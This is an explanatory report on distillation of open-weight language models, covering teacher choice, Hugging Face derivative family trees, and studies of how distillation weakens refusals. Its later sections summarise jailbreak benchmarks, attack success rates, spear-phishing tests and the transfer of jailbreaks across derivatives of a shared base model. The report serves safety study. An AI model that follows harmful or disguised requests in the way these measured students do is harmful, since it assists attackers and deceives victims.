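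If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary pretraining is better than distillation at every compute budget. Busbridge and colleagues point out that this should be expected, since otherwise training a second model first would beat training directly on the text. Distillation can be better if the developer trains several students from the same teacher or also uses the teacher as a product.

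Using an existing teacher also takes computation, because the developer has to run it on the training text. Training a student with 7 billion weights takes about 42 billion operations per token. A teacher that uses 37 billion weights per token, as R1 does, adds about 74 billion more. The total is nearly three times the computation of ordinary training, so the developer could instead train the student without a teacher on nearly three times as much text. This is one reason a huge teacher can be a poor choice. When the researchers counted all the computation, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student. A developer who saves the teacher's probabilities can reuse them for later students without running the teacher again.

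Large AI companies usually meet the conditions that make distillation worthwhile. DeepSeek and Alibaba wanted to release their largest models anyway, so using them as teachers added little cost. A small company can get a similar advantage by downloading another developer's open-weight model to use as a teacher.

These results are about predicting web text and may not apply to teaching a pretrained model to reason, as DeepSeek and Qwen did. They may also not hold for much longer training runs, such as Google's distillation of the smallest Gemma 3 model on 2 trillion tokens, about four times as many as in the longest run in the Apple study.

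### The capacity gap

A teacher can be too strong for its student, a problem researchers call the "capacity gap". *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) credits Cho and Hariharan with observing it in 2019. Busbridge and colleagues also found it, and their measurements suggest how it arises. As teachers improved, students matched them less closely. The teacher's improvement outweighed the poorer match up to a point, after which better teachers produced worse students.

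The formula makes this easier to see. Suppose a weak teacher has a loss of 2.5 and its student ends up 0.2 worse, at 2.7. A better teacher with a loss of 2.3 might leave a gap of 0.3, which gives a student at 2.6. An excellent teacher with a loss of 2.1 might leave a gap of 0.6, and its student would be back at 2.7. (These numbers are invented.)

The problem depends on how well each model can learn, which is affected by both its size and how much training it gets. A teacher that has trained for a long time can be too strong for a student of the same size, and a student that trains for longer can make use of a stronger teacher.

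Google's results fit this explanation. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google compared a small and a large teacher for the same student over training runs of various lengths. The small teacher was better for short runs and the large one for long runs. Google suspects that earlier researchers found small teachers better because they stopped training too soon. But it offers a different reason for the small teacher's early advantage, namely that a worse teacher's less precise targets help keep the student from overfitting.

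When a teacher is too strong for its student, a developer can put another model between them. In 2020, Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a medium-sized "teacher assistant" that learns from the large model and then teaches the small one. A newer variant changes teachers during training. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to get a series of increasingly strong teachers, such as saving copies of one teacher at different points in its training or pruning a large teacher to different sizes. These methods give the student more than one teacher, which makes its lineage harder to reconstruct.

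The effect of the capacity gap is less clear for students that learn from a teacher's written reasoning, as the R1 students did. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have reported the gap there too, and that either a difference in size or a mismatch in reasoning style, such as long versus short solutions, can cause it. But the paper questions whether the usual tests reflect the choice developers face in practice.

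### Which open models are distilled

Several developers of open-weight models say they distil their small models. Google says it trained every Gemma 3 model, from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, with distillation. During pretraining, the students learned from 256 of the teacher's probabilities at each position. Google then distilled them again from a large instruction-tuned model, which it does not name.

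The Qwen team distilled six of the eight Qwen3 models: five dense models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. It names Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teachers for the on-policy stage. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure for the lightweight versions of a later family that also handles images. Busbridge and colleagues list NVIDIA's Minitron and Apple's AFM among the model families that have benefited from distillation during pretraining.

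It is less clear whether Gemma 4, released in 2026, was distilled. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* never mentions distillation, and Google writes only that pretraining and later training were similar to Gemma 3's. It seems likely that Gemma 4 had a teacher too, but someone who downloads it can't confirm this from the documentation or learn which model the teacher was.

### How much of the teacher's ability the student gets

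A student can come close to its teacher in mathematics but remain far behind in other areas. The Qwen team tested R1 and its 32-billion-weight student on a wide range of tasks, along with Qwen's own largest model and distilled 8-billion-weight model.

| | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 98.0 | 97.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 85.7 | 76.0 |
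| AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 73.5 | 44.6 | 80.8 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 83.3 | 72.5 | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| Following instructions in 8 languages | 67.7 | 31.3 | 71.9 | 71.2 |
| Creative writing | 85.5 | 55.0 | 84.6 | 75.0 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 82.7 | 68.0 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

R1's student model scores 3 points below R1 on MATH-500, but about 30 points below it in creative writing and 36 points below it in following instructions in several languages. The gap is smallest in mathematics because most of the student's training examples were mathematics and code problems.

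The translated AIME problems are especially informative because the mathematics stays the same. R1 scores about 6 points lower on them than on the originals, and its student scores 28 points lower, so the student's skill seems to depend much more on the language of the question than R1's does. The student's base model may be partly responsible, since Qwen2.5 supported only 29 languages, but its effect can't be separated from that of the distillation data using this table.

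The gap was also wider on new problems. On AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek had released both models, R1 scored 70.0 percent and the student 49.6 percent, a gap of 20 points compared with 7 on the 2024 problems. Each year has only 30 problems, so some of the widening could be chance. The student may also have learned methods that work on a narrower range of problems, or its base model's pretraining data may have included some of the 2024 problems.

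Qwen3-8B shows that a distilled model can be broader than this. It has a quarter as many weights as R1's student, yet it follows instructions about as well as the largest Qwen3 model. The Qwen team distilled answers both with and without written reasoning, and it started from a newer base model trained on 119 languages, so either difference could explain the improvement. Qwen3-8B is still 11 points behind the largest model in regional knowledge, plausibly because facts take up space in the weights and a small model has less space, however well it is trained.

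Training a model on a broader range of tasks can also weaken a specialised skill. When the Qwen team gave Qwen3-32B further training on general tasks, its score for following instructions rose from 73.0 to 85.0 percent, while its AIME 2024 score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 percent and its programming score from 68.4 to 65.7 percent. The team accepted the loss because it wanted a more versatile model. A developer who cares mainly about mathematics scores could reasonably make the opposite choice, and the student would look excellent on the tests its developer chose to publish.

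## How one open release becomes thousands of models

Published test scores describe a student model as its developer released it, but many people use a version that somebody else has changed. Anyone who alters an open-weight model can publish the result without asking the original developer, and others can then alter that version too. Most of this sharing happens on the website of Hugging Face, the company that made DistilBERT, where users have published millions of models.

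### What published weights allow

The simplest thing to do with someone else's open-weight model is to run it as a teacher. A company that sells access to a model can charge for each answer, limit how many a customer collects and close accounts it suspects of distillation. A developer has none of these controls over a model that people have downloaded. Anyone running it can generate as much text as their hardware allows and use any of the three kinds of distillation. The developer doesn't see the prompts and may never learn that its model was used to train another.

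People can also change the weights directly. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting derivatives into four types: fine-tuned models, quantised models, adapters and merged models.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model's own weights unchanged. The most common kind is called LoRA. Suppose a layer of the base model stores its weights in a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million weights. The developer adds the product of two much thinner tables, *B* with 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows:

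$$W' = W + BA$$

Together *B* and *A* hold 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent as many as *W*, so training them takes far less memory than ordinary fine-tuning. The finished adapter is a small file that people can publish on its own. It works only with the base model, which users download separately.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, with no further training. The simplest method is to average them:

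$$W_{\text{merged}} = \lambda W_1 + (1-\lambda) W_2$$

Here λ sets how much each model contributes. Averaging usually works only if both models came from the same base, because otherwise the weight in a given position serves a different function in each. Someone might merge a model fine-tuned for medicine with one fine-tuned for French, hoping to keep some of both abilities. The merged model has two parents, and each may have had its own teacher.

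### The DeepSeek-R1 students and their descendants

DeepSeek trained all six of the R1 students on the same examples, but started each one from a different base model.

| Student | Base model | Developer of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba |
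| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Meta |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta |

The number at the end of each name gives the model's size in billions of weights.

Each of these models has two lines of descent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B got its starting weights from Meta and most of its training examples from an intermediate version of R1. It has the same teacher as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but Meta and Alibaba trained the two base models separately. It shares its starting weights with every other model built on Llama-3.1-8B, including many that never learned from R1.

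The students soon had derivatives of their own. On the day DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the American company Unsloth created a Hugging Face page for its own version, according to a record in the dataset that Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) published on the site for *Economies of Open Intelligence*, their study of Hugging Face downloads. Unsloth had converted the student to GGUF, a file format for running models, usually quantised ones, on ordinary computers.

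Other people trained the students further. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) fine-tuned them to refuse harmful requests, using 15,000 examples that R1 wrote after being told when to refuse. Other developers gave the students more reinforcement learning on mathematics. Li and colleagues used one of these improved models, with 7 billion weights, to teach the 1.5-billion-weight student in the experiments on good and bad teachers described earlier.

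| Model | Starting weights | New teacher |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mainly an intermediate version of R1 |
| Unsloth's GGUF version | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None |
| RealSafe-R1 (7 billion weights) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1 |
| Version with more reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None |
| Li and colleagues' student | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | The version with more reinforcement learning |

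The weights of the model in the last row derive from one Qwen model, and its teacher's weights derive from another. Both student and teacher were trained partly on R1's examples. If the model's page named only its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reader would not learn about the larger teacher.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

A model's page on Hugging Face can carry a tag that names its parent and the type of change, such as fine-tuning. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the tags of all 1.86 million models then on the site and joined them into family trees. The tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1 contained 146 derivatives spread over several generations. People had made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. The other 128 derivatives all descend from just two of those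 18, both fine-tuned.

Laufer and colleagues also found that models in the same family had more similar descriptions than models picked at random, but the descriptions of two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more like each other than like the parent's. This suggests that developers tend to make the same kinds of change. For example, derivatives often dropped other languages and listed only English. The comparison covers only what people wrote about the models, so it doesn't show that related models behave alike.

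Wei and colleagues built a larger network from 2,556,240 records that they collected in February 2026. They found 750,495 models with a usable link to a parent, then removed links that looked wrong, which left a network of 685,139 models.

| Type of derivative | Number |
|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Fine-tuned models | 243,502 |
| Quantised models | 124,908 |
| Merged models | 14,455 |
| Total | 653,042 |

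The network reportedly has 61,386 base models. Adding these to the derivatives gives about 29,000 more models than the network contains, which is almost exactly the number of derivatives that have derivatives of their own. These models therefore seem to be counted twice, as both base models and derivatives. If so, about 32,000 of the base models are originals, with an average of 20 recorded derivatives each.

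The average hides enormous differences, because most models have few derivatives or none. Among models with at least five direct derivatives, Wei and colleagues found that the numbers roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 1.92. The number of models with at least *k* direct derivatives then falls in proportion to *k* to the power of −0.92:

$$N(\geq k) \propto k^{-0.92}$$

According to this formula, for every 1,000 models with at least 10 direct derivatives, about 120 have at least 100, and about 14 have at least 1,000.

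Wei and colleagues also found that 43.7 percent of the models in the network belong to a single connected group. The group includes BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, which different companies trained from scratch, so its members don't all share a common ancestor. Models with more than one parent connect such families. NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, combines a Google image model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it links the Google model's relatives to Qwen's. The largest group of models with weights from the same original must be smaller than 43.7 percent of the network, but the published figures don't give its size.

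These studies also cover much more than chatbots. The model with the most direct derivatives in Laufer and colleagues' data was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

### Which models people download

A count of derivatives gives equal weight to a model that millions of people use and one that nobody has opened since its upload. Longpre and colleagues measured use by downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, because automated software often fetches the same model repeatedly, and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 models were fewer than half of those on the site but accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads.

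Downloads were very concentrated even among these. The researchers listed the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, and the lists contained only 2,875 different models. Those models accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads.

People often get a model from someone other than its developer. Among models published between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, a group that converts other developers' models for a desktop program, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4 percent. DeepSeek's own pages had 9.6 percent and Qwen's had 4.6 percent. A developer that adds a warning or a corrected file only to its own page may therefore miss many of its model's users.

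Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* describes an even more uneven distribution. The report found that 1.5 percent of model pages accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads and that 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). That would leave only about 430,000 models with at least 200 downloads, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier, so the two studies must have counted downloads differently. Both still found that a minority of models received nearly all downloads.

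The article also reports that most American open-weight models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese models. A publisher's location can therefore be a poor guide to where a model's weights came from.

### Qwen's derivatives

Qwen is now the most popular starting point for language models. Hugging Face had 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, according to the summer report as quoted by Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506. People added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026. Hugging Face's fall report put the total above 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). At 200 a day, the summer total would have reached 170,000 in about three months,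 so the two reports are consistent.

Alibaba's own count is much higher, at more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba may be including other websites, such as its own ModelScope, but the way Hugging Face assigns derivatives could also explain part of the difference. Hugging Face's summer report lists Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives and notes that many of Unsloth's models are versions of Qwen. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, the new model's tag may name that copy instead of Alibaba's original.

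Alibaba itself published very few of these derivatives. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, puts the number of GGUF conversions of Qwen models at 28,531, of which Qwen's own developers published 54.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a narrower count that leaves out many trivial copies. It counts only derivatives of about 1,500 leading language models, requires each derivative to have more than five downloads, and excludes files that were merely converted to run on a personal computer. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. The most common ancestor of new language models thus changed within about two years, although the older Llama derivatives are still available.

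Software now makes some of these uploads. The Phoenix article reports that in September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new pages on Hugging Face, including pages for datasets and applications as well as models.

### Missing parents and teachers

Wei and colleagues define all four types of derivative in their network by what happens to the weights. A student trained on another model's text has none of that model's weights, so it does not count as its derivative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B therefore counts as a derivative of Qwen, and none of the six students adds to R1's total. A student trained from random weights appears as an original model with no ancestors.

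Longpre and colleagues seem to treat derivation in the same way. In some of their analyses, they credit downloads of an adapted model, such as a fine-tuned or quantised one, to the developer of its base model. Their record for Unsloth's GGUF model lists DeepSeek's student as the base, and another entry in the record is just "Qwen". This probably means they traced the weights back past DeepSeek to Alibaba. Under that method, DeepSeek gets no credit for supplying the training examples.

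A developer can still mention the teacher in the model card, the document that describes a model on its page. The developer might also list the teacher in the base-model tag, but then a researcher who relies on the tags would wrongly conclude that the student has its teacher's weights.

Many records don't even name a base model. Wei and colleagues looked for one in each model's tags, then in the settings file that comes with an adapter, and finally in the model card. They found a usable link for only 29 percent of the records. The other 71 percent, about 1.8 million models, include some original models, so the share that leave out a parent is less than 71 percent. The exact share is unknown because original models and undocumented derivatives look the same in this data.

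The type of derivative also affects how often its link to the base model is recorded. Common software for making adapters writes the base model's name into the settings file automatically, but someone who uploads a fully fine-tuned model may have to add the name themselves. This may be one reason adapters are the largest group in the network.

Model cards do not reliably supply the missing information. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67 percent of models had one. The median card was about 240 words, and cards tended to get shorter as models passed from one developer to the next. Information about a teacher is therefore most likely to go missing in later generations, where there is also more to record.

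Even large companies' models have gaps in their recorded lineage. Wei and colleagues point out that Hugging Face may not show a link from Qwen2 to Qwen3, although one family clearly led to the other. Its tags also have no standard way to show that Qwen3's pretraining data included text written by Qwen2.5 models.

Outsiders can sometimes search a model's published training data for text from a teacher model, but publishing this data is becoming less common. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. To trace the ancestry of the remaining models, people have to compare the models' weights or behaviour.

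### What concentration means for safety

If a popular base model has a flaw, thousands of derivatives may have it too. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on a Qwen model can try it on other models with the same ancestor, including products whose names don't include "Qwen". Strengths may be inherited too. Good safety training in a popular base model could reach far more people than the same training in an obscure one, if it survives later changes.

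How much a derivative inherits probably depends on how it was made. Quantisation only rounds the base model's weights, so a quantised copy is likely to share most of its parent's flaws. An adapter is harder to predict because it leaves the original weights unchanged but adds a small number of new ones, which can still change the model's behaviour considerably. Quantised copies and adapters together make up about 60 percent of the derivatives in Wei and colleagues' network. None of these ecosystem studies tested whether derivatives shared a particular flaw, so their counts show only how many models could have inherited one.

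Flaws are difficult to correct after release. If Alibaba published a safer version of a Qwen model, existing derivatives would still be based on the old weights until their makers rebuilt them from the new version. Many of those makers may no longer maintain their models.

A safer derivative by someone else might not help much either, because developers usually keep building on the original. Wei and colleagues measured this with a score that they call the Model Disruption Index. For each derivative, they looked at the models that people published in the following 90 days. They counted those built on the derivative but not its parent (*X*), those built on the parent but not the derivative (*Z*), and those built on both (*Y*). Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is:

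$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{X - Z}{X + Y + Z}$$

If three new models used only the derivative, two used only the parent and one used both, the score would be (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17. A score of −1 means every new model used only the parent.

The average score was −0.53, and the most common was about −1. These figures cover only the 29,286 derivatives on which somebody built another model. The other 95 percent had no recorded descendants. Part of the result is arithmetic, since a derivative of a very popular model competes with everything else that people build on its parent. A safety fix released as a derivative would face the same competition. RealSafe-R1 could make the R1 students safer for people who download it, while most new derivatives continued to start from DeepSeek's versions.

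Concentration among teachers could matter just as much, and none of these studies measures it. The six R1 students all learned from the same examples, but a researcher who looked only at their weights would see two separate families, four models built on Qwen and two on Llama. If the examples contained a harmful pattern, it could appear in both families, and a search for a common base model would not find the cause.

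## What happens to refusals and other safety training

A student can pick up a harmful pattern from its teacher, and it can also lose good behaviour that its base model had. Refusals are the easiest such behaviour to measure. Researchers send a model harmful requests, and a second model, the judge, classifies each response as safe or unsafe. To find out what distillation changed, they need results for the base model, the teacher and the student, but most studies compare only two of the three.

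### Refusals before and after distillation

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested all three for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the largest of the R1 students. Its base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, already had safety training from Meta, which distillation could weaken. The researchers used four sets of harmful tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The other three cover cyberattacks (377 prompts), misuse of a tool that runs code for the model (500 prompts) and spear phishing (200 conversations in which the model is told to deceive a victim played by another model). The table also includes OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for comparison.

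| Percentage of safe responses | Base model | Student | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| Cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a code tool | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Spear phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The student was less safe than its base model on all four, with by far the largest drop on the code tool. On AIR-Bench, it did more than 20 points worse in some categories, including security risks, but 11 points better on hate and toxicity. The student was also no more willing to help with harmless requests. On 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, the base model fully answered 96.8 percent and the student 94.8 percent, a difference of five questions.

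The student's unsafe responses were also more useful to an attacker than the base model's. A grading model scored each model from 0 to 5 for its skill at manipulation in the phishing conversations. The base model averaged 1.61, the student 1.96 and R1 2.89. Distillation had improved the student's reasoning, which also helps with harmful tasks it doesn't refuse.

Other students lost much more. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, compared four distilled reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they started from. They tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised to get around refusals.

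| Student | Base model | Refusals on StrongREJECT (%) | Refusals on WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.2 → 37.3 | 10.7 → 12.5 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.0 → 46.0 | 13.3 → 5.8 |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.0 → 49.4 | 13.3 → 4.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.6 → 89.2 | 19.5 → 28.3 |

The three Qwen students lost about half or more of their refusals. DeepSeek's student lost about 6 points on plain requests and became better at resisting jailbreaks, although it still refused fewer than a third of them. The amount of training can't explain the difference, because DeepSeek's student lost less despite training on about 800,000 examples, compared with about 1,000 for s1.1. One possible explanation is that the roughly 200,000 general examples in DeepSeek's set included some refusals, but DeepSeek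 has not published the set, so outsiders can't check. The students also differ in size and model family.

### The R1 students in Chinese

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from the telecoms company China Unicom, tested all six R1 students in Chinese. It used CHiSafetyBench, which has multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and open questions that a model should refuse. The first figure in each cell is for an instruction-tuned Qwen or Llama model of the same size, and the second is for DeepSeek's student.

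| Student | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Refusals (%) | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama-8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama-70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

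Accuracy was lower for four of the six students, and all six did worse on questions about discrimination. The 7-billion-weight student had the largest drop on those questions, from 61.5 to 36.1 percent. The researchers conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe. The other two measures support this conclusion much less strongly. Refusal rates changed by less than 5 points, and four of the six students gave fewer harmful responses than the models in the comparison.

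The comparison is also flawed because the researchers treat the instruction-tuned models as the students' base models, which is true only of the Llama-70B student. The other five started from versions without that training. The Qwen-14B student, for example, can't have lost safety training that Alibaba gave only to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Only the Llama-70B student allows a before-and-after comparison. Its accuracy fell by about 5 points, while refusals rose slightly and harmful responses halved.

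### Students trained on refusals

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training students on refusals made them less safe, the opposite of what we would expect if students lose their refusals because their training examples contain too few. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, they sent 28,190 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and fine-tuned three open-weight models on its responses. They then tested the students on 3,150 different harmful prompts in ten languages, including some languages that were not in the training set. The teacher gave unsafe responses to 3.1 percent of the test prompts.

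| Student | Unsafe responses before (%) | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The increase for Llama could easily be chance. The other two increases are more reliable. Over repeated runs, Gemma averaged 19.7 percent and Qwen 8.6 percent. Updating all of Gemma's weights instead of training a small adapter gave 19.8 percent, so the adapter didn't cause the increase. The rate also rose in larger models, by 8.4 points for a Llama model with 13 billion weights, 6.8 points for a Gemma model with 12 billion and 0.9 points for a Qwen model with 14 billion.

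The researchers suggest three causes that may reinforce one another, and focus most on the kind of responses o1-mini wrote. Another model sorted the training responses and classed 57.2 percent as simple refusals and 33.1 percent as "boundary" responses, which are safe but engage with a sensitive subject. Examples include careful discussions of controversial history and role-play that the teacher steered away from harm. A student trained on many boundary responses may learn to engage with harmful prompts without learning where the teacher would stop.

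The last column of the table supports this explanation. When trained only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half. But the smaller dataset also meant less training, which could account for some of the improvement.

Another suggested cause is that the students amplified the teacher's mistakes. If o1-mini failed on the training prompts as often as on the test prompts, about 870 of its responses were unsafe. That is a small share of the data, but researchers have found that even a few harmful examples can damage a model's safety training.

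The remaining suggested explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases what a network learned before. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues cite lower scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Llama fell from 70.4 to 62.6 percent, Gemma from 60.6 to 53.0 and Qwen from 92.1 to 87.5. But scores fell about as much in the students trained only on simple refusals, to 61.5 percent for Llama, 55.3 for Gemma and 87.7 for Qwen, and two of those three became safer. Forgetting of this general kind therefore can't fully explain the unsafe responses.

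Some of the apparent loss may come from better language skills. Before training, 87 percent of Qwen's responses in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant. The judge counted these as invalid, not unsafe, so part of the model's good score came from being unable to answer. Training made it somewhat more fluent, and its unsafe responses increased as its invalid ones decreased.

### Unsafe teachers and lost training

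A student could give more unsafe responses because its teacher did, or because the new training weakened what its base model had learned. The results for R1-Distill-Llama-70B show signs of both. On cyberattacks, the student's score of 22.3 percent lies between the base model's 27.1 and R1's 7.4, as would be expected if it had partly copied an unsafe teacher. On AIR-Bench and the code tool, the student was less safe than both other models, so copying R1 can't fully explain the results.

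Zhou and colleagues tested the finished R1, but an intermediate version wrote most of the student's examples. The real teacher may therefore have been less safe than the table suggests. But its examples were mostly mathematics and code, so it had little opportunity to show unsafe behaviour.

A more controlled experiment found losses even with safety-trained teachers and harmless data. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used instruction-tuned models from three families, with a larger model teaching a smaller one each time. They used logit distillation on about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Gemma-2-2B's attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that got the unwanted response, rose from 16.0 to 51.4 percent on a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. (A teacher whose own refusals are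 weak can pass that weakness on through harmless data, but these teachers had ordinary safety training.)

The researchers also fine-tuned the same students on the same examples without a teacher. Gemma's attack success rate still reached 53.2 percent, so the teacher made almost no difference. The teacher mattered more for Llama-3.2-3B, whose rate on another benchmark, HarmBench, rose from 12.2 percent to 22.5 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 39.8 percent with distillation. Much of the damage that people attribute to distillation may therefore come from any further training on ordinary tasks, though a teacher sometimes makes it worse.

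Budathoki and colleagues looked for the damage inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average list for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a "refusal direction", along which the model separates the two kinds. After distillation, the Gemma student's direction had a similarity of 0.53 to the original, where 1 means no change. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts along it shrank from 369 to 176. This fits the idea that new training partly overwrites the old.

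A student can keep its refusal direction and still comply with harmful requests. In one version of the experiment, the Llama student's direction stayed almost the same, with a similarity of 0.97 and no reduction in the gap. Its attack success rate on HarmBench still rose from 12.2 to 29.8 percent. Checking a student's internal representations therefore can't replace testing its responses.

Distillation can disrupt a model's internal representations as well as its safety training. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's R1 students with the Cogito models, a second set of distilled models that another developer made from the same Llama and Qwen models using a different method. The internal representations of the Cogito version of Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to the original's, with an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.09 for the R1 student.

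Deniz and colleagues also report that R1 distillation cut "adversarial robustness" from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100. This score measures whether a model still classifies a text correctly after someone has subtly changed the wording, so it does not directly measure refusals. Random guessing would get a third to a half of such questions right, far more than the student did. This suggests that many of the student's answers were in the wrong format and that changes in wording explain only part of the drop.

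### The effect of the prompt template

Chatbots use a template that adds markers showing where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. To find out whether it mattered if the training examples had these markers, Budathoki's team trained each student once with its usual chat template and once on plain text, then tested every student with the chat template. They measured usefulness by how much the students' answers to ordinary instructions overlapped with reference answers.

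| Student and benchmark | Attack success rate before (%) | After training with template | After training without | Usefulness before | With template | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 | 22.4 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 19.8 | 29.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 24.0 |

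Leaving out the template prevented most of the safety loss for Gemma and Qwen, but also most of the improvement in usefulness. For Llama, it prevented less than half of the safety loss and nearly half of the improvement. Using the template in half of the examples protected safety poorly. Gemma gained almost the full improvement in usefulness, but its attack success rate still rose to 38.9 percent.

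The researchers then gave the template to only the teacher or only the student during training. They conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage, but their figures suggest that the cause is using the template with both models. Attacks on Gemma succeeded 51.4 percent of the time when both models used the template, 18.3 percent when only the student did, and 16.9 percent when only the teacher did. A mismatch may make the teacher's probabilities less useful for training, so these students may have stayed safe partly because they learned less.

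Budathoki and colleagues suggest training without the template and deploying with it. This could help a company that runs the model itself and controls how prompts reach it. It protects an open-weight model much less, because anyone running the model can leave the template out. On plain text, the Gemma student trained without the template had an attack success rate of 41.0 percent on SORRY-Bench, compared with 19.9 percent for the original model. Its refusals had weakened, but mainly in the format it had trained on.

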